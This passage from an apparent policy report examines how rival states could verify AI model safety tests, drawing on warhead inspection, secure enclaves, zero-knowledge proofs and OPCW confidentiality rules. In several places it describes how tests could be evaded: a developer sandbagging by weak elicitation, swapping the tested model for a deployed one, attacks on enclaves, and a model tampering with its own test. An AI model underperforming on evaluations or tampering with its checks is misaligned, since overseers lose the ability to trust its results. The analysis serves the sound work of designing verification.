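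Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition. At the first, the IAEA would accept only material that no longer held any secrets. At the second, it would accept material still in secret forms, without asking whether it came from a warhead. At the third, it would confirm that each item was a warhead or component of a particular model, and at the fourth, it would follow weapons from the moment they left their missiles. The three parties chose the second level because it seemed difficult but achievable. They therefore asked only whether an object contained enough weapons-grade plutonium to matter, not whether it was a warhead.

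The parties to the Trilateral Initiative first looked for a measurement that inspectors could see in full without learning anything secret. They found none, because every method they considered would have revealed weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). They settled on attribute checks behind an information barrier. The design included a watchdog that would disable the machine if anyone opened it. It also included plutonium samples that would pass or fail each check, so that inspectors could confirm that the machine could show a red light for a failed check.

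The host country would manufacture each machine and certify that it leaked nothing. This satisfied the host, but the inspectors would have to use equipment built by the people they were inspecting, and their normal methods of authenticating it would not work under the host's security rules. In late 2001, Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

By November 2001 the two governments were close to agreeing on a model legal text, but they ended the project the following year. Shea mainly blames the Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested than their predecessors. In Shea's later summary, they decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". A separate American-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away from the project.

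The project's final report, in 2002, found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. That finding was probably too optimistic. Yan and Glaser record that nobody had finished building, certifying and demonstrating AVNG when the project closed, and authentication was still unsolved only months earlier. The project ended for political reasons before anyone could find out whether the machine would satisfy both sides in routine use.

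Russian and American laboratories later completed AVNG under a different agreement and demonstrated it at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, in June 2009. It worked on samples containing several kilograms of plutonium, but by then there was no inspection system to use it in. Shea and Rockwood (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model legal text could still be a basis for new agreements.

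In 2011 China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry completed an information barrier that checks six plutonium attributes and works much like the American machine shown at Los Alamos. Yan was at that institute when he wrote the review with Glaser, of Princeton University, so at least some specialists in the two countries already discuss the problem in the same terms.

### Equipment that two countries build together

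Britain and Norway tried designing an information barrier together, so that neither would have to accept one designed by the other. They practised on a mock-up bomb called Odin, which contained ordinary radioactive sources in place of plutonium. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played a non-nuclear inspector. According to the UK Government (2010), the teams first tested their barrier in the field in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway.

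Hoibraten (2011) describes the information barrier as simple, modular, portable and battery-powered, with cheap commercial parts. Britain and Norway agreed on one design and each built a copy, so each side could study every component at home. During an inspection, Britain would still have to confirm that the machine in the Norwegian facility matched the design. Hoibraten warns that a barrier's usefulness is limited by how much its users trust it.

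Much of the later work therefore concerned people. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative*, a report covering 2010 to 2015, describes six exercises that the organisers designed with King's College London to study how confidence builds during an inspection. Participants came from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States.

Confidence was fragile even between Britain and the United States when they rehearsed a warhead dismantlement in 2010 and 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017), their 1958 agreement on sharing nuclear secrets gave them a secure setting for developing inspection methods. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes how confusion and friction soon developed between the people playing host and monitor. Rivals in a real inspection would have far more reason to interpret a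 mistake as cheating.

### Proving a match without measuring the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the *zero-knowledge proof*, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

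Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014) explains the method with marbles. Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number without revealing it. Out of Bob's sight, she puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. She then empties one cup into each bucket, and Bob counts 100 marbles in both, so he learns that the cups held the same number but not what it was.

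Suppose Alice cheats and one cup holds only 20 marbles. She could put 80 in one bucket to make up the difference, but Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket. Half the time he will pair them the wrong way for her and count 110 and 90. If they play ten rounds with fresh buckets, Alice has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected.

In an inspection, a beam of neutrons passes through the sealed warhead onto a set of detectors, and denser parts of the warhead block more of the beam. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) proposes detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. These detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. The host exposes them to neutrons before the inspection, so each one already holds a secret number of bubbles, called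 the *preload*.

The table shows three detectors that would each collect 1,000 bubbles on average if nothing stood in the beam. The dummy has less dense material in the middle, so more neutrons get through.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles a real warhead adds | 700 | 400 | 700 |
| Secret preload | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bubbles the dummy adds | 700 | 550 | 700 |
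| Total for the dummy | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

The host prepares the preloads in pairs, and the inspector chooses which of each pair to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object under inspection. If both objects are real warheads, every detector ends up at about 1,000, a number the inspector knew before the measurement began.

### Why the preload needs random noise

Real neutron counts vary by chance. They follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If a detector collects 1,000 bubbles on average, a single count will typically differ from that average by about √1,000, or 32.

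This variation could reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in every centre detector, the totals would still average 1,000, but only the 400 bubbles from the inspection would vary, so the typical error would be √400, or 20. After enough measurements, the inspector could calculate that the variance was 400 and work out how many neutrons had passed through the middle of the warhead.

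The host therefore lets the preload vary too, with a mean of 600 and a variance of 600. The variances then add up to 1,000, the same as for an empty beam. The inspector could have generated the same numbers with a random-number program, so he learns nothing from them. The dummy's 1,150, by contrast, is nearly five standard deviations too high.

### The 2016 experiment

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood. They used seven preloaded detectors and added up ten exposures for each arrangement, giving an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

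The team tested one arrangement of cubes that matched the reference and four that did not. The matching arrangement gave totals scattered around 1,191, with about the variance they had predicted. They easily detected three of the fakes, in which they had swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth, in which they had replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, was harder to detect. Its P value was 0.013, meaning that a genuine object would look at least that odd about once in 77 tests. An inspector who rejected every such result would wrongly accuse some honest hosts, so the team suggested repeating the test or using a stricter criterion.

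Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a cheat would escape in a larger inspection. Suppose the host presents a genuine reference and nine identical dummies, with one preload that suits the reference and nine that suit the dummies. The inspector pairs them at random. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the genuine preload lands on the reference, in which case everything passes. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and suppose the test misses it 10% of the time:

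P(escape) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Two independent rounds reduce this to under 4%.

The experiment showed that the physics works for simple objects. It used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, and the people who built the equipment acted as both inspector and inspected party. The results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a complicated warhead in front of suspicious officials.

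### What can still go wrong

A panel mostly of researchers from Sandia, which had developed a competing template system, reviewed the proposal in 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, objected that the method proves only that objects are the same. If the reference were an empty box, other empty boxes would pass. Philippe and colleagues accept that the inspector needs at least one genuine warhead, and the panel saw no way to avoid this requirement.

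The panel's second concern was that the secret is safe only when the test succeeds. If the object doesn't match, the totals depart from 1,000 in ways that partly reveal the preload. The physicist John Finney, quoted in Physics World, welcomed this because a host who cheats risks leaking its own secrets. But an accident could also expose an honest host's secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would count only the preloaded bubbles and see a complete negative image of the warhead.

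Averaging repeated measurements can also reveal small errors in the preloads. In the 2016 experiment, the preloads were off by less than 2%, or at most about 24 bubbles. An error that size is hard to detect in a single total of 1,191, which varies randomly by about 35. Averaging 25 such totals reduces the random variation to about 7, which makes an error of 24 obvious. Marleau and colleagues suggested tipping all the detectors into a box before counting, so that nobody could tell which part of the warhead each one had faced, though they weren't sure this would remove every clue.

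They thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable whatever detector the two sides used. Other teams have since tried methods based on different physics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes placing a plutonium filter of secret composition beside the warhead, so the inspector learns only about the two combined. Even so, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2023 paper, judged that the best way to inspect a warhead had not been fully worked out despite decades of research.

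### What carries over to AI tests

The most useful lesson for A and B may be the Trilateral Initiative's choice of a narrower question. No machine can directly answer "Is this model harmless?", just as none can directly answer "Is this a warhead?" But a computer could check whether a model answered fewer than 40 of a set of 200 questions correctly, and show a green light if it did. As with plutonium, the two sides would have to fix the threshold in advance, because if B could choose a new threshold for each check, eight results would be enough to reveal the exact score.

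A and B could also follow the British and Norwegian practice of agreeing on one design and each building a copy. Keeping the equipment simple would be much harder, because a frontier model needs racks of advanced chips that neither side could examine transistor by transistor, while Odin's inspectors needed a battery-powered box with a detector. Some parts of a digital barrier could still be joint. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes, partly for political reasons, combining American and Russian hash functions, which are formulas that turn a file into a short code. A and B could similarly combine an American and a Chinese function to record which model A had tested.

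Random choice protects information less well in AI tests than in warhead inspection. In one version of the marble game, Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets, and Bob checks nine pairs chosen at random before using the tenth. State A could likewise write ten question sets and let state B read nine and run the tenth on its model. Bob learns nothing from the opened buckets because they hold random numbers of marbles, but B would learn a great deal from nine sets of weapons questions.

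### Where models differ from warheads

A warhead inspection checks that something is present, while a no-uplift finding claims that something is absent, so the host's incentives are reversed. A host that shields its plutonium from the detector gets a red light and fails the inspection, so it has an incentive to help the detector work well. In an uplift test, A gets a green light when its model scores low, which can happen because its testers write poor prompts or the model does not show its full ability. A can therefore cheat simply by trying less hard, whereas a host would have to supply real plutonium to cheat an attribute check.

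Plutonium's mass doesn't change from day to day or depend on how an inspector words a question, and a seal on the container can show that nobody has changed the contents. A model's measured ability depends on elicitation. Even if the model's files never change, someone may find a better prompt next month, and a green light that was accurate at the time of the test would become misleading. The barrier's designers also have to decide who marks the answers. A detector can count neutrons automatically, but an expert or another AI model has to judge an open-ended reply about laboratory work, and B would have to trust that judge as well.

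AI also has no obvious equivalent of the golden warhead. A template shows that two things match, but developers release a new model because it differs from the old one. Even if both states agreed that an older model was harmless, A couldn't use it as a template to prove that a new model was harmless. A template could still show that the model A released is the one it had tested. B might choose that model from those already serving A's customers, as an inspector might choose a warhead from a deployed missile.

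Finally, the secrets inside a warhead container all belong to the host. The inspector brings an agreed, unclassified question, so the barrier only has to stop information flowing from the host to the inspector. In an AI test, B might not trust a test that A wrote and would probably prefer its own questions, which could reveal B's weapons knowledge and biodefence worries to A. A's model would have to read those questions on A's computers without A's engineers seeing them, and B would have to learn nothing about the model beyond the result.

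## Testing an AI model without revealing the test or the model

Computers can already do much of what A and B would need. A *trusted execution environment* (also called a secure enclave, or just an enclave) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that runs code on data that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners used one to test a model without showing the testers its weights or the developer the questions. But these organisations were friendly, and rival states would care much more about who made the chip, owned the building and wrote the test.

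### How an enclave keeps two secrets

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who pulled out the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

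B also needs to check what software the machine is running, which encryption alone doesn't allow. As the software loads, the chip computes its hash, which changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the hash with its private key. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. If the software is open source, B can build its own copy, compute the hash and check that it matches the one in the attestation.

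Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use these tools to test a model. With A as the developer and B as the tester, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. A and B agree on what the enclave will release, such as whether the model answered fewer than 40 of 200 questions correctly.
2. One of them starts the enclave. That side can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
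3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it independently. The request includes a fresh number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
4. A sends in its weights and B its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

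The fifth step is a problem because the code itself may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### Three experiments

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, ran a first pilot in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). A Cambridge team built its own prototype (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, *Attestable Audits*, 2025). The August 2026 test was the first of the three with real secrets on both sides.

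| | OpenMined pilot, 2024 | Cambridge prototype, 2025 | Google DeepMind test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | 5 rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unused prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, and a private set from Singapore's institute |
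| Hardware | Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud | Four ordinary processor cores in Amazon's cloud | One Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud |
| Real secrets | None | None | Model and questions |

In the 2024 pilot, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and the biology questions stood in for AISI's confidential ones. The participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, and the participants spent the rest reaching agreement. Two rival governments checking each other's code for hidden tricks would presumably need weeks.

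The testers in the pilot could also see the model's architecture, which did no harm because the model was public. Trask and colleagues warned that a large cluster could leak more information, because the timing of messages between its chips might reveal something about the model.

The Cambridge prototype ran on ordinary processor cores instead of a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, ordinary cores without one cost $2.61, and the GPU cost $0.12. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for ordinary cores without an enclave. Enclaves on newer GPUs add far less overhead. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite under 5%, though this is an earlier Nvidia figure, not a measurement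 from the August test.

The Cambridge team also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A state that wanted a no-uplift finding might welcome this loss in performance, so B would have to insist on testing the full model.

### Whether the August test involved weapons

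*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the third experiment on 27 August. Its main purpose was to keep developers' models from seeing test questions in advance, because that inflates their scores. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one set of prompts, supplied by the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

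Some of the prompts concerned weapons. AVERI's set covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. It came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's prompts were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

AILuminate checks whether a model responds acceptably to harmful requests, and refusing usually counts as acceptable. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of what the model could do with its refusals removed. Trask and colleagues publish no scores and do not say how many of the prompts concerned weapons. The test is good evidence that weapons-related prompts can pass through an enclave, but it did not measure uplift.

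It also relied on more trust than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and graded them by hand. If B did the same, it would have a transcript of the replies, and A would not know what B had asked. B could fill the test with problems from its own weapons laboratories and use A's model to help solve them. A would therefore have to insist that only a score leave the enclave, so a program inside would have to do the grading. That is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for open-ended replies.

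AVERI also made concessions. Rewriting Google's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so outsiders could not inspect all the code. They also could not rebuild the exact operating system, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services both signed and checked the attestation.

Model size is another obstacle. The test used a single chip with 80 GB of memory and one of Google's smaller models. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 GB, which would require at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of chips next, where the timing leaks that worried the 2024 team could appear.

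### Who made the chip and who runs the cloud

An enclave is safe as long as the chip's maker and the cloud's owner do not work together against the user. Trask and colleagues think users can often count on this, because the two companies have little reason to collude. That argument fails between Washington and Beijing, since a government could order both companies to cooperate. All the chips and clouds in the three experiments were American. In August, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the check on the attestation, so a Chinese official would think that the party being inspected had run most of the test itself.

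The lowest layer of a chip's software is secret, so users have to trust the chip's maker. Trask and colleagues reply that every customer gets the same version, so a cloud company cannot vary it to target one victim. This reasonably addresses the risk of a dishonest cloud company, but it offers little protection against an intelligence service, which might put the same backdoor in every chip and use it only once.

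Even an honest manufacturer can make mistakes that leave an enclave open to attack. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that use side channels, malicious interrupts and manipulated memory addresses. A cloud company that tried one of these on a customer would risk its business, but a government that kept the machine in its own building could try them for months. If it extracted the chip's private key, it could also forge attestations.

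A and B could run the test on two chips from different makers, perhaps one American and one Chinese. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. If each chip has an independent 5% chance of being compromised and the two results have to match, the chance that a cheat controls both chips is 0.25%. But either chip alone can leak the weights and the questions, so the chance of a leak rises from 5% to nearly 10%. B gets most of the benefit, while A bears most of the risk because its frontier model could leak.

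### Relying on walls and guards instead

Rivals that trust no chip maker could rely on physical control instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

For an uplift test, the two states could establish physical control by jointly building and guarding a small computer room. They would pick chips at random from a large commercial stock, cut the room off from every network, shield it against radio signals and let out only a green or red light. Afterwards they would destroy everything that had stored data. A trapdoor that leaks secrets is much less useful to a spy who can't get a signal in or out, but a trapdoor that falsifies the result would still work. This setup resembles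 the information barriers used in warhead inspection, with racks of chips in place of a detector.

The hardest part would be persuading A to bring a closed model's weights into a room that B's guards can enter. The weights fit on a few storage drives, and one theft would harm A far more than the test could help it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours several overlapping checks, so that a cheater has to defeat more than one. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates a few years' work for sensitive cases, which surely include a weapons test on an unreleased frontier model.

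### Commitments and hashed answers

Some simpler tools need no special chip. A *cryptographic commitment* is a published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it, so that others can detect later changes. A could hash its question set together with a long random number, send B the hash, and keep the questions and the number secret. If A later showed both to B or an inspector, they could recompute the hash and confirm that A had changed nothing. The random number stops B from guessing short documents. If A committed to a pass mark between 0 and 200 without one, B could hash all 201 possibilities and find the right one immediately.

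A commitment proves that a test existed before its result was known, but the developer may have committed to other tests as well. Suppose A commits to ten tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and then reveals only one that its model passed. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model has a 65% chance of passing at least one of them. To prevent this, A and B would have to agree in advance how many commitments each may make.

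*Hashmarks* protect an answer key in a similar way. The test writers publish the questions in plain text along with a hash of each correct answer. A developer hashes its model's answer and checks whether the hashes match. The published hash lets someone who already knows the answer confirm it but reveals little to anyone else.

Hashmarks work only if the answers are exact and hard to guess. Changing one letter of an answer produces a completely different hash. If a question has a yes-or-no answer, anyone can hash both options and see which one matches. Test writers can slow down guessing by choosing a hash that takes longer to compute, such as a minute on one processor core. If an answer is one of 10,000 possible names, trying them all would then take about a week on one core, but only a minute for a government with 10,000 cores. Hashmarks therefore offer some protection against a terrorist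 with a laptop but almost none against B, and an AI model could help either of them try the most likely answers first.

The questions stay public, so the idea and attention hazards remain. The most informative uplift questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, also seldom have a one-word answer that two experts would spell the same way.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a hashmark, B would still have to trust A's report of the model's score. A zero-knowledge proof could provide evidence for that score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer can prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights. The developer can then combine many such proofs into a single proof of the model's score. B can check the proof mathematically,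 without having to trust the computer's manufacturer.

The drawback is that proofs are slow to generate. In 2024, South and colleagues took about 46 minutes to prove one step of a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, although checking the proof took under three seconds. Provers have since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes, and that a leading system for proving whole replies can handle 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine.

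At that speed, a test with 200 questions and 500-token replies would take between 10 and 19 hours to prove, which a government could easily manage. Proving the 100 million tokens of a full-length attempt at The Last Ones, an agent task, would take one machine roughly one to two years. A could divide the work among many machines, but its frontier model would also be much larger than the ones in these measurements.

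Newer results look faster but have limitations. *Sable* (2026) reports proving a sequence of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds, after a one-time preparation of about 24 minutes. Nearly all the tokens were input, and the version that would hide the model's secrets is "not yet built". *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's layers separately and projects that this would take about two minutes on 12 GPUs, but for a model only the size of GPT-2.

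A zero-knowledge proof can hide A's model from B, but A still sees B's questions because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. This would be true even if the proof took no time or computation. To hide both the model and the questions without an enclave, A would have to run the model on questions that stay encrypted throughout, which takes even more computation. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit public questions, or secret ones that A wrote itself.

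In *P⁴Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues apply the technique to published problems. Developers prove, without revealing the answers, that their models answered correctly. Zhao and colleagues tried this on two kinds of mathematical problem, whose solutions a computer can check by formula, but no formula can check advice about laboratory work.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A could test a harmless model in the enclave and give its customers a different one. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to prevent this. After an audit, the enclave publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hash of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers then use a model running inside another enclave, and that enclave stops if the model's hash does not match the one in the audit.

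South and colleagues suggest occasional challenges as a less demanding option. A customer picks a reply, and the developer has to prove that it came from the tested model. If A secretly used another model for 5% of its replies, 60 random challenges would detect this about 95% of the time.

Both methods cover only the models that A lets outsiders use. B may worry more about a model that A keeps for its army, but A will not let B challenge that one. The hash is also an unreliable guide to danger. If A retrains the model slightly to fix a spelling habit, the hash changes and the old result no longer applies. Yet a cleverer prompt can make the model more dangerous without changing the hash.

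### Whether the hidden questions are any good

The answer depends mostly on which state supplies the test questions. If B supplies its own, it already knows what the test contains, and A never sees it. As long as the enclave stays secure, this makes the second and third premises of the dilemma much weaker. B can judge the test without A having to show it one, and neither state reveals weapons knowledge or biodefence worries to the other.

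But A can't see the test questions, so B could include some about code-breaking or chip design and use the score to estimate A's lead. Even a score from biology questions alone gives B some idea of that lead, so the third premise still holds for competitive intelligence, though less so if only a pass or fail leaves the enclave.

If A writes the questions, B again cannot tell whether the test is empty. South and colleagues call results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum". They suggest comparing two models on the same hidden test, or proving separate facts about the questions. Enclaves would let B extend the comparison by running its own models on the test. If B brings ten models that it knows to be dangerous and the test flags nine, B's best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, which it can calculate without seeing the questions.

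With only ten models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. At the top of that range, and with the same 5% false-alarm rate as before, a pass would lower B's suspicion only from 30% to about 17%. B would also need a supply of dangerous models, which it might not want to admit having. None of the three experiments included anything like this.

An attestation can't show that the agreed code drew out everything the model could do, so the first premise, that a finding is only as strong as its test, still holds. Good elicitation takes trial and error, in which testers read the model's replies, change the prompts and try again. B's testers can hardly do this if they see only a score, but letting the replies leave the enclave would give them A's transcripts.

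Agent tasks fit an enclave fairly well because a program can often score them. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could catch a model that tampered with its own test, because the hash would stop matching and the run would halt. That seems optimistic, because the chip measures software as it loads, and they also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its attestation.

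An expert red-team exercise is much harder to seal, because the experts have to read the model's answers. A trial with human participants is harder still. The 77 novices who used AI in the Massachusetts laboratory trial needed to read its advice for weeks, so a sealed machine that showed only a final score would not have worked. For now, enclaves are best suited to question sets, which provide little evidence about whether a beginner could do the work.

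## Confidentiality rules of the chemical and nuclear inspectorates

Enclaves work badly when people have to read the model's answers. If B's experts are to read some of A's material, the two states need rules about what those experts may see, write down and repeat. Two international inspectorates have used such rules for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The United States and China belong to both, so their officials already give secrets to inspectors under these rules.

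### What chemical inspectors may collect

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, first limits how much inspectors gather. They may ask only for what they need to check compliance, and they may not record anything irrelevant they happen to see. Papers needed for a single site can be kept locked up there. As far as inspections allow, staff in The Hague store data in a form that hides which facility it came from.

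The OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels in its policy on confidentiality:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty or a member's interests | Routine correspondence, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, customer lists |

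The state that supplies information chooses its classification level, and nobody may lower it without that state's written consent. If a state shows an inspector something sensitive without choosing a level, the inspector must treat it as Highly Protected. When American officials seriously doubt which level their own country's secrets need, they choose the lower one, but a stricter default makes sense for an inspectorate because the secrets belong to another state.

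Access depends on need-to-know, and even the most senior staff have no automatic right to read a file. Each job description states which secrets the holder may see. Access to Highly Protected information also requires written authorisation, case by case. The organisation logs each time a staff member opens a confidential file. It must also tell a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to information about that state. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the annex separately forbids former staff to disclose secrets, with no time limit.

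The organisation gives every member the other members' declarations about their chemical industries and any weapons stocks, because its confidentiality policy treats members as having an unconditional need to know. A member cannot use a secrecy label to hide a violation. Governments that receive confidential information must protect it at the level marked and, if asked, name the people who have seen it.

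### Managed access

During any inspection, the host may point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty gives the host more ways to protect sensitive items during *challenge inspections*, which one member can demand at short notice almost anywhere on another's territory. Under the rules for *managed access*, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose at random. The host may do this as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to investigate.

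The host must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covers is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, a company might cover a reaction vessel's control panel to hide secret temperature settings, but let inspectors sample the vessel's output.

Nobody knows how well this would work in a real confrontation. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, written around 2014, recorded that there had never been a challenge inspection, and there appears to have been none since. Routine visits are to sites the host has declared, where it has usually had time to prepare.

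### Software that reports only matches

A sample from a chemical plant can show whether the plant makes weapons, but it may also reveal the company's catalyst, impurities and the rest of its recipe. The inspectors addressed this by analysing the whole sample but looking at only a small part of the result.

The OPCW inspectors' main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records a *mass spectrum* for each one, a pattern that identifies the compound. A program called AMDIS compares these patterns with a library from the OPCW's database. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US government guide for companies, explains that the program counts a compound as identified if the match exceeds 80% and displays only the compounds it was set to look for. The guide calls this "blinding" software. The instrument can detect a listed chemical at a few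 parts per million, but it can't measure how much is there. Inspectors therefore learn almost nothing beyond whether a listed chemical is present.

This resembles the information barriers for warheads, except that the inspectors are usually checking that something is absent. That makes it a closer parallel to a no-uplift finding, and it has the same weakness, because a faulty instrument can detect nothing even when something is present. The inspectors guard against this by running a mixture of known chemicals through the instrument before the samples and again at the end of the day. If the instrument misses a chemical they know is in the mixture, they can't trust a clean result.

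Inspectors divide each sample into eight parts. In the American procedure, two are for analysis on site, four are in reserve for outside laboratories, the host keeps one, and the host and inspectors hold the last one jointly. If the host and inspectors later disagree about the result, they can test the same material again.

Blind analysis can find only chemicals that are on the list. By 2014 the database held data on about 5,000 chemicals, but the OPCW acknowledged that the one a plant was making might not be among them. It also warned that false alarms could have serious political consequences, and that the restricted mode some companies demand could stop chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. When OPCW analysts investigate an alleged chemical attack, they drop the restriction and look for unlisted chemicals too.

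Members have to agree on what goes into the database. Laboratories submit measurements, which a group of experts evaluates by consensus. According to the OPCW (2024), the group sends those it finds technically valid to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council to approve them. A company can therefore find out beforehand exactly what the software will look for.

### The American ban on sending samples abroad

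If an on-site analysis is inconclusive, the treaty lets inspectors send samples to at least two approved laboratories elsewhere. The United States accepted this only in part. The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the treaty on 24 April, with conditions binding on the president. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* records 28 conditions and a vote of 74 to 26 (Clinton, 1997). Condition 18 forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, and Congress put the same ban into law.

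The United States can still satisfy the two-laboratory rule because it has two approved laboratories, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory identifies as the Army's forensic centre at Edgewood and Livermore's Forensic Science Center. Both work for the American government, however, so another country that suspected the United States of cheating would have to rely on their analysis. Outside laboratories are mainly for resolving ambiguous results, so the ban applies when an independent opinion would be most useful.

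Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* predicted that other countries would copy American exceptions and use them to block the analysis of samples that the United States wanted tested. State A would probably insist on a similar exception barring its model weights from leaving the country. If it did, it could hardly object when State B did the same.

### How the OPCW handles leaks

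If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General has to investigate. Serving staff face disciplinary action, while former staff can receive a written censure, lose financial benefits or be barred from working for the organisation again. In serious cases, the Director-General can waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret could not claim compensation from it under the treaty.

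The Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people from five regions of the world, handles disputes over leaks that involve both a member state and the organisation. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can also bring a dispute to the Commission and agree in advance to be bound by its decision. There is no well-known case of the Commission settling a dispute, so its value is hard to judge.

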